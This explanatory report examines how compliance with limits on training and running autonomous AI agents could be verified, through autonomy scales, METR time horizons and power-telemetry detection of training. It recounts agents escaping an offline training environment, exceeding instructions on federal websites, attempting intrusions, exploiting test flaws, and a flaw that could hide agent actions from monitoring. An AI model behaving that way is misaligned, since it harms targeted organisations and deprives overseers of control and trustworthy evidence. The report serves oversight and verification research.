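# Verifying compliance with restrictions on training and deploying autonomous AI agents

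## What an autonomous agent is and what a verifier must show

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. Businesses use agents to write software, search the web and handle correspondence. Some researchers, and the heads of some companies that build agents, want limits on training or using them. Someone then has to check whether people comply with those limits. This verifier may be a state checking on another state, an international body or a private auditor. The operator is the party being checked, which controls the chips or the online service on which a forbidden agent would run.

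Much of the thinking about verification comes from arms control. Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. A mechanism doesn't have to prove compliance, and how much confidence it adds depends heavily on the agent's components.

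### How a model becomes an agent

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. In current systems the model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. The model cannot open a file or send an email on its own. The scaffold is ordinary software that calls the model in a loop, gives it tools and stores its notes. Few people need to write a scaffold from scratch, because they can build one with published packages called agent frameworks.

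Suppose the owner of a small firm instructs an agent to find the customers who have not paid their September invoices and remind them. The scaffold combines the instruction with a description of the available tools: one runs commands on a folder of files, one sends email, and one ends the task. It passes this text to the model. The model's first output is a request for the folder's contents. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), adds the list of file names to the text and calls the model again. The second output is a request for the invoice list and the bank statement. The third lists two customers without a matching payment and contains a command to save their names in a notes file. The notes serve as the agent's memory, which matters in longer tasks because a model can process only a limited amount of text per call.

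On the fourth call, the model outputs a reminder and the first customer's address, but the email bounces, which the owner hadn't planned for. The error message goes into the text like any other result, and on the fifth call the model outputs a request to search the folder for another address. After eight calls, both reminders have gone out and the task is over.

How autonomous all this was depends on permissions. If the scaffold holds each email until the owner clicks to approve it, a person still controls the actions that matter. Without the click, the same system is an autonomous agent. The difference can be a single setting in the scaffold, while the model is identical and the chips do almost the same work, so a verifier who examines only the model or the chips may be unable to tell the two apart. (Where to draw the line on autonomy so that anyone can measure it is a problem in itself.)

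### Training, inference and weight updates

Everything in the invoice example was inference, which means running a trained model to produce output without changing its parameters. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers, often many billions, that determine the model's output for a given input. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As a common rule of thumb, each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. A single server with a few AI chips can run quite a large model.

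Training sets a model's parameters. Developers start with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and continue with post-training, which shapes its behaviour. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *pacing our model development* describes as a method that uses feedback to improve how models behave. To train an agent this way, a developer has the model attempt tasks and scores the attempts. In long-horizon reinforcement learning, the tasks take many steps. Each recorded attempt, or rollout, is itself inference and uses a scaffold, tools and a sandbox. A developer who trains an agent this way is therefore also running it, usually in many copies.

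The weight update is what makes this process training. After a batch of text or rollouts, the training software calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the result, and makes it. The update is θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the measured error, ∇L for its gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and η for a small step size. Computing the gradient brings the total to roughly six operations per parameter per token. When many chips share the job, they also have to exchange gradients, which contain far more data than the text that passes in and out during inference. Scher and Thiergart discuss a possible check based on this difference, in which a group of, say, 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves, while the links out of the group would be limited to a rate that suffices for text but not for gradients.

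### Two kinds of rule, their supporters and their opponents

A rule can limit either training models for autonomy or running agents. At the frontier, a training limit binds a few developers with large clusters of chips, whose training runs can last for weeks or months. A limit on running agents binds anyone who has a model and a scaffold, even if the rule permits the model itself.

Most work on verification concerns large-scale activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, partly so that the checks leave smaller activities alone. A big autonomy-training run would fall within that scope, but the invoice agent would be far too small. Scher and Thiergart work mainly with caps on the size of pre-training runs and acknowledge that future agreements may need to address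 post-training or inference. They argue that monitoring inference is hard because the verifier has to know about all of it. They think it is promising to keep a model's weights from leaving a data centre and then watch that data centre closely. That could work for a hosted model, which runs on a provider's servers, but not for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can already download.

The proposals differ in what they would stop. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that developers build a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. Researchers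 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty based on limits on training, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, have also called for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

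Opponents mostly cite competition. President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers, but the Los Angeles Times reports that he also told reporters the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that advocates of restraint "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Baker and colleagues found the same reasoning in Congress in 2024, when technology lobbyists appear to have defeated a push for regulation by warning that strict rules would give China the advantage. They add that the Chinese government retreated from its own stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was the greater threat.

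Verification answers this objection only in part. It could reassure a government that its rival is not secretly racing ahead, which is why Baker and colleagues think agreements may depend on it. It offers much less to a government that wants to extend a lead. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that an international agreement may be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls on chips and strong security around model weights preserve the American lead. Domestic regulation could then be enough. Baker and colleagues also warn that unrestrained checks could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

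### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, restricted both training and deployment of its own AI agents. On September 20 an agent in one of its training runs reached the public internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. The company stopped that run and later extended the pause to "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" on its most capable models, according to its report, which the Indian news agency IANS quotes in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. The model involved in the incident would not go back into training.

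OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted both reinforcement learning and "internal inference" of its frontier models that day, 11 days after the pause began. That would date the pause to September 20, the day of the incident. But OpenAI's own report says the wider halt came some time after the company stopped the single run, so the general pause was probably shorter than 11 days. The public learned of its end 22 days late, and the press reports mention no outsider who had noticed.

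The wording of OpenAI's statement is the first obstacle to outside verification. As IANS quotes it, the statement does not list the "most capable models", and "with tool-use" may qualify inference alone or all three activities. Such details also mattered in an earlier pause, which came in July, according to the Los Angeles Times, after the disclosure of a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gives as background that incident and early signs that a forthcoming model might have critical cyber capabilities. The company halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller-scale training and testing continued, and OpenAI said it had not paused all research, training or products,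 so busy chips in its data centres would have been consistent with compliance.

Outsiders had evidence about what OpenAI's agents had done earlier. Hours before the September pause became public, the company disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had reached no nonpublic information and that the Department of Education found no sign of impact on its website or databases. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site, which OpenAI has not confirmed. This evidence about the agents' conduct in the summer has no bearing on whether training was paused in late September.

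METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI systems for safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes. So the only public evidence that the pause took place, and that it covered what OpenAI said it covered, is OpenAI's own account. There is no particular reason to think that account is dishonest, but an honest operator can still be wrong about its own systems. Since July, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. A verifier who relies on an operator's reports will also miss whatever the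 operator has missed.

### What a verifier must show, and how often a check errs

According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier has to establish that the declared uses of computing power comply with the rule and that there are no undeclared uses. For OpenAI's pause, the verifier would have to confirm what the company's known clusters were running between September 20 and October 1, and that the halted work was not continuing on other chips. Success at both would show only compliance with the technical rule, and Baker and colleagues say that whether the rule makes anyone safer is a separate question.

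A check's detection rate is the share of real violations that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that it flags by mistake. How often its flags are right also depends on how common violations are. If 10 of 10,000 accounts using a hosted model are running forbidden agents, a check with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 9 of the 10 and about 100 innocent accounts, so only about 8% of its flags are right. In general, the chance that a flagged case is a real violation is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of cases that are violations. A 1% false-alarm rate is manageable across a few dozen data centres, since inspectors can visit any site that a check flags, but across millions of accounts it means tens of thousands of wrong accusations.

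Duration also affects the chance of detection. If a check has a 10% chance each week of catching a forbidden training run, and the weeks are independent, it will catch a run lasting half a year with probability 1 − 0.9²⁶, or about 94%. False alarms accumulate over that time too, but the verifier gets repeated chances to catch the run. The invoice agent finishes in minutes, so a weekly check would have at most one chance to catch it.

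Combining checks helps under a similar condition, that they fail independently. Two such checks that each catch 70% of violations together miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Baker and colleagues rely on this when they propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. The independence is easy to overstate, since an operator who moves the work to chips the verifier does not know about escapes every check on the known ones. A detection rate measured on cooperative operators may also fall sharply against one who is trying to hide. Scher and Thiergart, who assume the adversary is a well-resourced state, expect such evasion to make it difficult to tell workloads apart by measures such as power consumption, though less so if the verifier gets temporary access to the code.

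### Where evidence can arise

An agent leaves traces in up to five places, but these traces can be slight, as in the invoice task. In that task, the owner uses a hosted model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another.

| Place | What the invoice agent leaves there | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Eight short bursts of work on chips that also serve other customers | The operator of the chips |
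| Hosting service | Eight API calls from one account, with much of the text repeated from call to call | The model's provider |
| Agent software | A log of tool requests, and the setting that governs approval | The firm's owner |
| Outside services | Three emails, one of which bounced | The email provider and the recipients |
| The model itself | Nothing, unless its developer trained it to refuse such work | Whoever holds the weights |

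If the owner switches to an open-weight model running on an office computer, the owner will also control the evidence in the first two rows. A verifier will then have only the emails and any refusals the developer trained into the model.

Verifiers can also get evidence from people. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies make up three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues describe. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective and note that both have strong precedent. Unlike most of the hardware proposals, these two methods need no new technology. They suit a laboratory where hundreds of employees would know about a forbidden training run, but if the owner of a small firm sets up an agent alone, there is no colleague to report it.

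## Where to draw the line on autonomy so that it can be measured

One setting can turn an assistant into an autonomous agent, so a rule against such agents needs a line that nobody can cross without leaving a record the verifier can obtain. Official definitions are too loose for this. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) cites two, and neither gives an inspector anything to count. The EU's AI Act refers to systems with "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and American technical guidance from 2005 treats a system as fully autonomous if people expect it to accomplish its mission without human intervention.

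A rule could limit how many actions an agent can take in a row without a person's approval, or how many hours it can run unattended. It could also ban certain tools or stop agents from starting other agents. These are all limits on conduct, meaning how someone sets up and runs an agent. A limit on capability would forbid models that can complete tasks above a certain length, however people use them.

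### Published scales of autonomy

Scales of autonomy are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that regulation can be based on. According to the European think tank interface, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses levels of autonomy to allocate liability, so the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for damage it causes while driving itself.

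For AI agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists scales based on the agent's task performance, on the agent's role and on the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, chose the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they classified products as of June 2025. (Their "operator" is a user who directs an agent, not the party that controls the hardware.)

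| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback while the agent plans and acts | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and approves consequential actions | Devin, a coding agent |
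| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | The AI Scientist, a research agent |

The invoice agent is at level 4 if the owner approves each email, and close to level 5 if not. Other scales define the levels differently. On the five-step scale in *Recursive Governance* (2026), an agent reaches the top level when nobody reviews its individual actions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reserves its top level for agents that can delegate to subordinates. An agent that works alone and unreviewed would be at the top level of the first scale but one level below the top of the second, so a law that banned "the highest level of autonomy" would be unclear.

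One way to assign autonomy levels, proposed by Feng and colleagues, is to run the agent on a set of tasks with no help from a user. If it reaches a chosen pass rate, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, a user adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes, and the more help it needs, the lower its level. The level therefore depends on the agent's capability, so a weak agent that fails alone gets a low level even if its owner leaves it running unattended.

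Cihon and colleagues assessed autonomy by reading code rather than running it. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Seven of the ten got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, which means that their agents never consult the user. The raters' agreement on Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for the actions available to the agent.

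### What would show that someone had crossed a line

A limit of, say, ten consecutive actions without approval would be checked against a log of every tool request and approval, with times. The person or firm running the agent usually holds this log and could alter it. Counting is also difficult because actions vary in size. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click. A script that changes a thousand files may count as one action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts only the actions that software cannot show to comply with a security policy. This ties the count more closely to risk but makes it depend on who wrote the policy.

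An approval limit is also easy to satisfy in form only, by having a person approve everything unread. AutoGen has a mode that asks for human input at every step but can continue after a delay if nobody answers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its configuration indicates. The paper proposes measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Someone who approves 600 actions in an hour has an average of six seconds for each. A low rejection rate is weaker evidence, since the agent may simply be good. The paper's more telling test is to add wrong but harmless proposals to the queue, block them before they take effect and count how many the reviewer catches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) would count a reviewer as oversight only if that person met set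 conditions.

Hours of unattended running are simpler to record. The provider of a hosted model has the times of all calls, independently of the user, but someone who runs an open-weight model holds the only record. OpenAI already counts such hours internally. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that use had risen to 5.7 "agent workdays" of eight hours per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours of work in a day, possible only because most researchers run several agents at once. A limit on consecutive hours would not capture growth from running more agents in parallel. It would also permit more work as agents get faster, and a user could technically comply by sending a meaningless message every 50 minutes.

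A ban on classes of tool, such as code execution, payments or messaging, can be partly checked against outside records. Banks record payments and email providers record messages, whatever the scaffold's own log contains. But code execution lets an agent take any action that software can take, so a ban on payment tools achieves little if the agent can still run code. A developer could also appear to comply by declaring an incomplete list of tools. *Recursive Governance*, for example, scores the tools that a developer has declared, not the calls that the agent makes.

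Autonomy is also separate from tool access. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. It has high autonomy but low agency, which they define as the capacity to act on an intention. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise puts human involvement on one five-level axis and the tools and data an agent can reach on another. A tool ban would permit the calculator agent but forbid an email assistant whose owner reads and approves every message.

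The ability to start further agents is visible mainly in the code. Raters in the AutoGen study agreed most (0.67) on how an application organises its agents, and one AutoGen feature can permit the creation of sub-agents without limit. Whoever has the scaffold can see this evidence, but a hosting provider may see only that an account has begun making more calls at the same time. This criterion is weak because it depends on how an agent is defined. Many scaffolds call one model with several sets of instructions (a planner, a writer, a critic), and a developer can describe the result as several agents or as one. A firm could also have an employee nominally start each agent.

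### Task length as a legal threshold

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits the curve P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)), where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are the fitted parameters. The 50% horizon is the t at which P = 0.5, which is e^(a/b).

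A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that it is not the length of time an agent can act alone, and that agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people. A legal limit of eight hours on this scale would therefore not prevent anyone from running an agent for a week.

Recent time horizon estimates are unreliable, mainly because the test tasks are too short for the newest models. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was using, in which only five of 228 tasks were that long. Estimates below 16 hours also have wide error bars. METR (2026), a January post by one of the original paper's main authors, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence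 interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

Cheating makes the uncertainty worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated on its usual scaffold. Suppose a law had forbidden models with a horizon above eight hours. With cheating scored as failure, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, so the model might have been within the limit. With cheating attempts excluded, the estimate was 71 hours and the whole interval (13 to 11,400 hours) was above the limit. With cheating scored as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust, so a developer could dispute a finding based on any of them.

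METR's November 2026 report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays The Information's account correctly, recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

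A longer task suite doesn't settle which tasks a law should count. In the January post, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The iXBT article reports that agents complete 46% of the tasks in OpenAI's own research work that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of hours rather than a week. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such company data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Equal multiples of task length also don't mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

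A coarse threshold might still work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in human task completion times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change doubling times. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is a bit over four months of progress. That error is tolerable if lawmakers want to stop models ten times more capable than today's, but not if they must distinguish between two current models.

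Whoever tests the model holds the evidence but needs the developer's help to get it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post, and warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A developer would be complying only in form if its model did badly on the test and well elsewhere. *How to game the METR plot* notes that an earlier test suite had only 14 tasks in the decisive range, so one or two results could shift the measured time horizon considerably. The essay is about developers who want a higher value, but under a legal limit they would want a lower one.

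### Four systems under three lines

Suppose a rule sets three limits: no more than ten consecutive actions without approval, no more than one hour running without human input, and no access to code execution, payments or messaging. Four ordinary systems would fare as follows.

| System | Ten actions | One hour | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that runs 15 web searches in two minutes to answer a question | Breach | Allowed | Allowed |
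| Coding assistant whose user approves every edit and command | Allowed | Allowed | Breach |
| Coding agent that works through the night with nobody watching | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Email assistant that wakes at seven each morning and sends routine replies, six actions in two minutes | Allowed | Allowed | Breach |

The limits give the same result only for the overnight run. The chatbot breaches the action limit even though it can only read. Raising the limit to 20 would allow the chatbot, but it would also allow an agent that sends 20 emails. The coding assistant breaches the tool limit even though a person has approved everything it does.

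The email assistant is the most awkward case. Each run is short enough to stay within both numerical limits, yet in a month the assistant takes about 180 actions that nobody has approved. If the rule counted actions across runs, the assistant would breach it on its second morning. If the rule covered only systems that breach at least two limits, it would exempt the chatbot and the coding assistant, but also the email assistant.

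### Capability lines against conduct lines

If all four systems used the same model, they would all fall on the same side of a capability line. Supporters of such a line can argue that this makes it easier to verify. An evaluator tests a model once, ideally before release, and changing a scaffold's settings doesn't change the result. Nobody has to monitor users, and the rule binds only a few developers, as a limit on training does. Companies have found capability lines practical enough to use in their own policies. Feng and colleagues noted in 2025 that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously as a risk threshold.

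The obvious objection to a line based on capability is that it forbids harmless uses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a highly capable system may operate under close supervision, so capability alone does not determine how much freedom a system has. A ban on the model used in the overnight run would also take it away from the programmer who approves every command. Defenders of the ban can answer that changing one setting turns the supervised use into the unsupervised one. They can also cite Feng and colleagues, who argue that if an agent can earn money after one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs none.

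That answer is reasonable for very capable models, where a mistake could be serious, but it is a poor one for the models most people use, because the ban would have major drawbacks and still miss many agents. The invoice task doesn't require an exceptional model, since even a weak model can be fully autonomous on a simple job. A better scaffold can also improve the performance of a model that the rule permits.

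The claim about easier verification is also only partly right. It holds for a coarse threshold when the developer cooperates, but not for a precise threshold at the frontier, where estimates of a single model's time horizon range from 11 to over 270 hours. In that case, a bank's record of a payment is much stronger evidence than a time horizon.

Feng and colleagues propose a middle course called autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, with evidence that it behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The body would test the agent and certify a maximum level for that combination of model, tools and environment. A change to any of them could require a new certificate. This would avoid restricting the coding assistant, but the verifier would have to confirm that the agent people run is the one that passed the test, and users would still control the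 approval setting.

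## Detecting model training from power draw and chip telemetry

A limit on training has the advantage that it doesn't depend on an approval setting in somebody's scaffold. Training leaves a pattern in the chips' power draw, and three studies from 2026 measured how reliably a verifier could recognise it. One used sensors built into the chips, one a probe around a power cable, and one a simulated meter for a whole data centre. All three methods look for training of any kind, so they cannot show whether the model being trained is an agent. Running the invoice agent would correctly count as inference.

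### Why training leaves a physical trace

Inference consists only of forward passes, from input to output, while training adds a backward pass to compute the gradient. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that the extra operations make training about three times as energy-intensive per token. An operator can spread this energy use over a longer time but cannot avoid it. A verifier who doesn't know the number of tokens can't apply the ratio directly and has to look at how the power draw varies.

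Power draw dips briefly during the weight update, probably because the update's speed depends on how fast the chip can move parameters in and out of memory, not on how fast it can do arithmetic. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this dip makes training especially easy to recognise on a single chip.

Power draw follows a slower rhythm when thousands of chips train one model together. In synchronous training, each chip processes its share of the data, then all the chips exchange gradients before any of them starts the next round. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle as lasting about a second, with computing taking up 55 to 80% of it and power dropping by about 30% during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply that shields the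 grid from these swings, describes a larger drop. It says that the power of an NVIDIA H100 chip falls by 80% within milliseconds, and that a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts.

Operators see such swings in practice. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a single large pre-training job can produce them across a whole data centre and put the power grid at risk. Splitting the job between sites doesn't remove the rhythm. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), every site in a divided job follows the same cycle. (That paper describes the exchange as a short spike in power rather than a dip, but a detector that looks for repetition can use either.)

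### Telling training from inference on individual chips

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine measurements that NVIDIA's chips already report, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. They took readings once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine types of chip, from a laptop card to data-centre models. The workloads included ordinary training, language-model inference, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and training disguised as something else. The researchers split the readings into 30-second windows, calculated 166 statistics for each window and fed these into a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees (here 400).

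The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. That false-alarm rate is high for routine monitoring. If 1% of the windows in a data centre came from training, only about a quarter of the flags would be right, by the formula given earlier. A verifier can set a stricter threshold but would then miss more training. The pattern over time is essential because, in a separate test, 35% of 286 configurations that were not training looked like training on a static measure, the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic.

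The 98.2% covers the whole collection, including kinds of disguise that the classifier was trained on. (Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly cite it as the average over unfamiliar disguises.) To test unfamiliar ones, Rahman and Tajdari left out one of 20 families of disguise at a time, trained the classifier on everything else and measured how often it caught the missing family. The average was 95.2%, or 92.2% including disguises that the researchers had designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Detection rates for those disguises ranged from 43 to 87%. They had escaped the earlier version up to 94% of the time, and the classifier caught all of them once it had been trained on examples.

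Rahman and Tajdari call an operator with such inside knowledge a disaster scenario. Under a treaty, it could be normal, because a state would be unlikely to accept a detector it was not allowed to examine. The results are more encouraging for training on several chips at once, where the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs, partly because traffic between chips reveals training. But the largest machine in the study had eight chips, all the hardware came from NVIDIA, and none of the workloads resembled a service with many simultaneous users.

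Gargiulo and Kulp measured power from outside the chip, using a current probe clamped around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. The probe took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 undisguised recordings covered 25 workloads unrelated to AI and 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. A two-stage random forest distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Always guessing "training" would have been 55% accurate. Accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings, so such fast sampling was unnecessary.

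Some features of the experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. Every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, and the inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not text generation. The experiment also used just one chip, so nobody knows yet whether a classifier built on data from that chip would work on another.

All three teams have ties to verification proposals. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would require a way to tell training from inference. Kulp worked on the RAND paper about verification, as did Mauricio Baker, who co-wrote the facility study. Rahman and Tajdari have published their code, and Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, so sceptics can try to defeat the detectors.

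### Following a drifting rhythm at the facility meter

Putting a probe on every chip in a large data centre would take a huge effort, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that a verifier would usually have to rely on a meter at the rack or at the building's power input. Measurements from whole facilities are proprietary, so they simulated the power draw. They used Ko and Zhu's model for training and built their own for inference, which they have not checked against real traces. In each simulated facility, one dominant job, either a training run or inference, accounts for 90% of the peak power of the AI work, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest.

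The training rhythm is hard to find at this distance because it drifts. One overheated chip or congested link slows every round until it recovers, which can take seconds or hours. A standard test for a peak at one fixed frequency detected 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm typically drifted by 0.1 cycles per second and 23% when it drifted by 0.4.

Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where researchers also have to follow a faint tone whose pitch wanders. It divides a five-minute power record into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame it calculates how much of the variation in power occurs at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. A frequency's score L is the logarithm of its strength relative to the median in that frame. The method then looks for the path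 through the frames, one frequency per frame, with the highest value of

V = (1/N) [ΣL(kⱼ, j) − Σ|kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

where N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the frequency chosen in frame j, counted in steps of 1/16 cycle per second. The first sum rewards a path for staying on strong frequencies, and the second deducts one point for every step between neighbouring frames. When a training rhythm speeds up by one step and stays there, a path that follows it loses a single point and gains in every later frame. Inference produces strong frequencies too, but they jump around at random, so a path that chased them would lose more in deductions than it gained. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of all the possible paths without having to try each one.

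With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, this tracker caught every simulated run with a drift of up to 0.4 cycles per second, 99% of runs at 0.8 and 96% at 1.5. It is designed for synchronous training, and none of the three studies shows that it can detect asynchronous reinforcement learning.

A simple meter is enough if it takes about two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced it to 32%, because a one-second average covers a whole cycle and the rise and fall cancel out. Many meters filter out fast variations before they sample, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the highest frequency in the search. Existing equipment may not meet these requirements. In the 100-megawatt cluster, the rack power supplies average over one second and the operator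 logs the result every few seconds, so a verifier would probably have to install its own meter.

### What a detection establishes

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reported that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power draw. Later studies give such rates, but only for compliant workloads that the researchers chose. The tracker detects a repeating schedule, and loads other than training can repeat too. In a further simulation, Kimpson and colleagues tested their detection rules on five loads that were not training, including a regular stream of inference requests and the oscillation of a power controller. The rules classified each of them as training at least 97% of the time. Real services might also be misclassified, such as servers that only process prompts, or large batches of inference run overnight. Before trusting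 a 1% false-alarm rate, a verifier would have to calibrate the tracker on the facility being monitored, using records from a time when no training was known to be taking place there.

Even if the false-positive rate were truly 1%, a compliant facility would be flagged about three times a day, because a day has 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine evidence across windows. They compare each window's score with those of 5,000 simulated windows without the dominant training run, take the share p that score at least as high, and convert it into e = 1/(2√p). The test multiplies these values as the windows come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that outscores all 5,000 multiplies the product by about 35, so two in a row at the start would set off the alarm, while an average window (p = 0.5) multiplies it by 0.7. If the windows are independent,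 the chance that a compliant facility ever sets off the alarm stays below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 compliant facilities set it off within a day, which is consistent with that limit.

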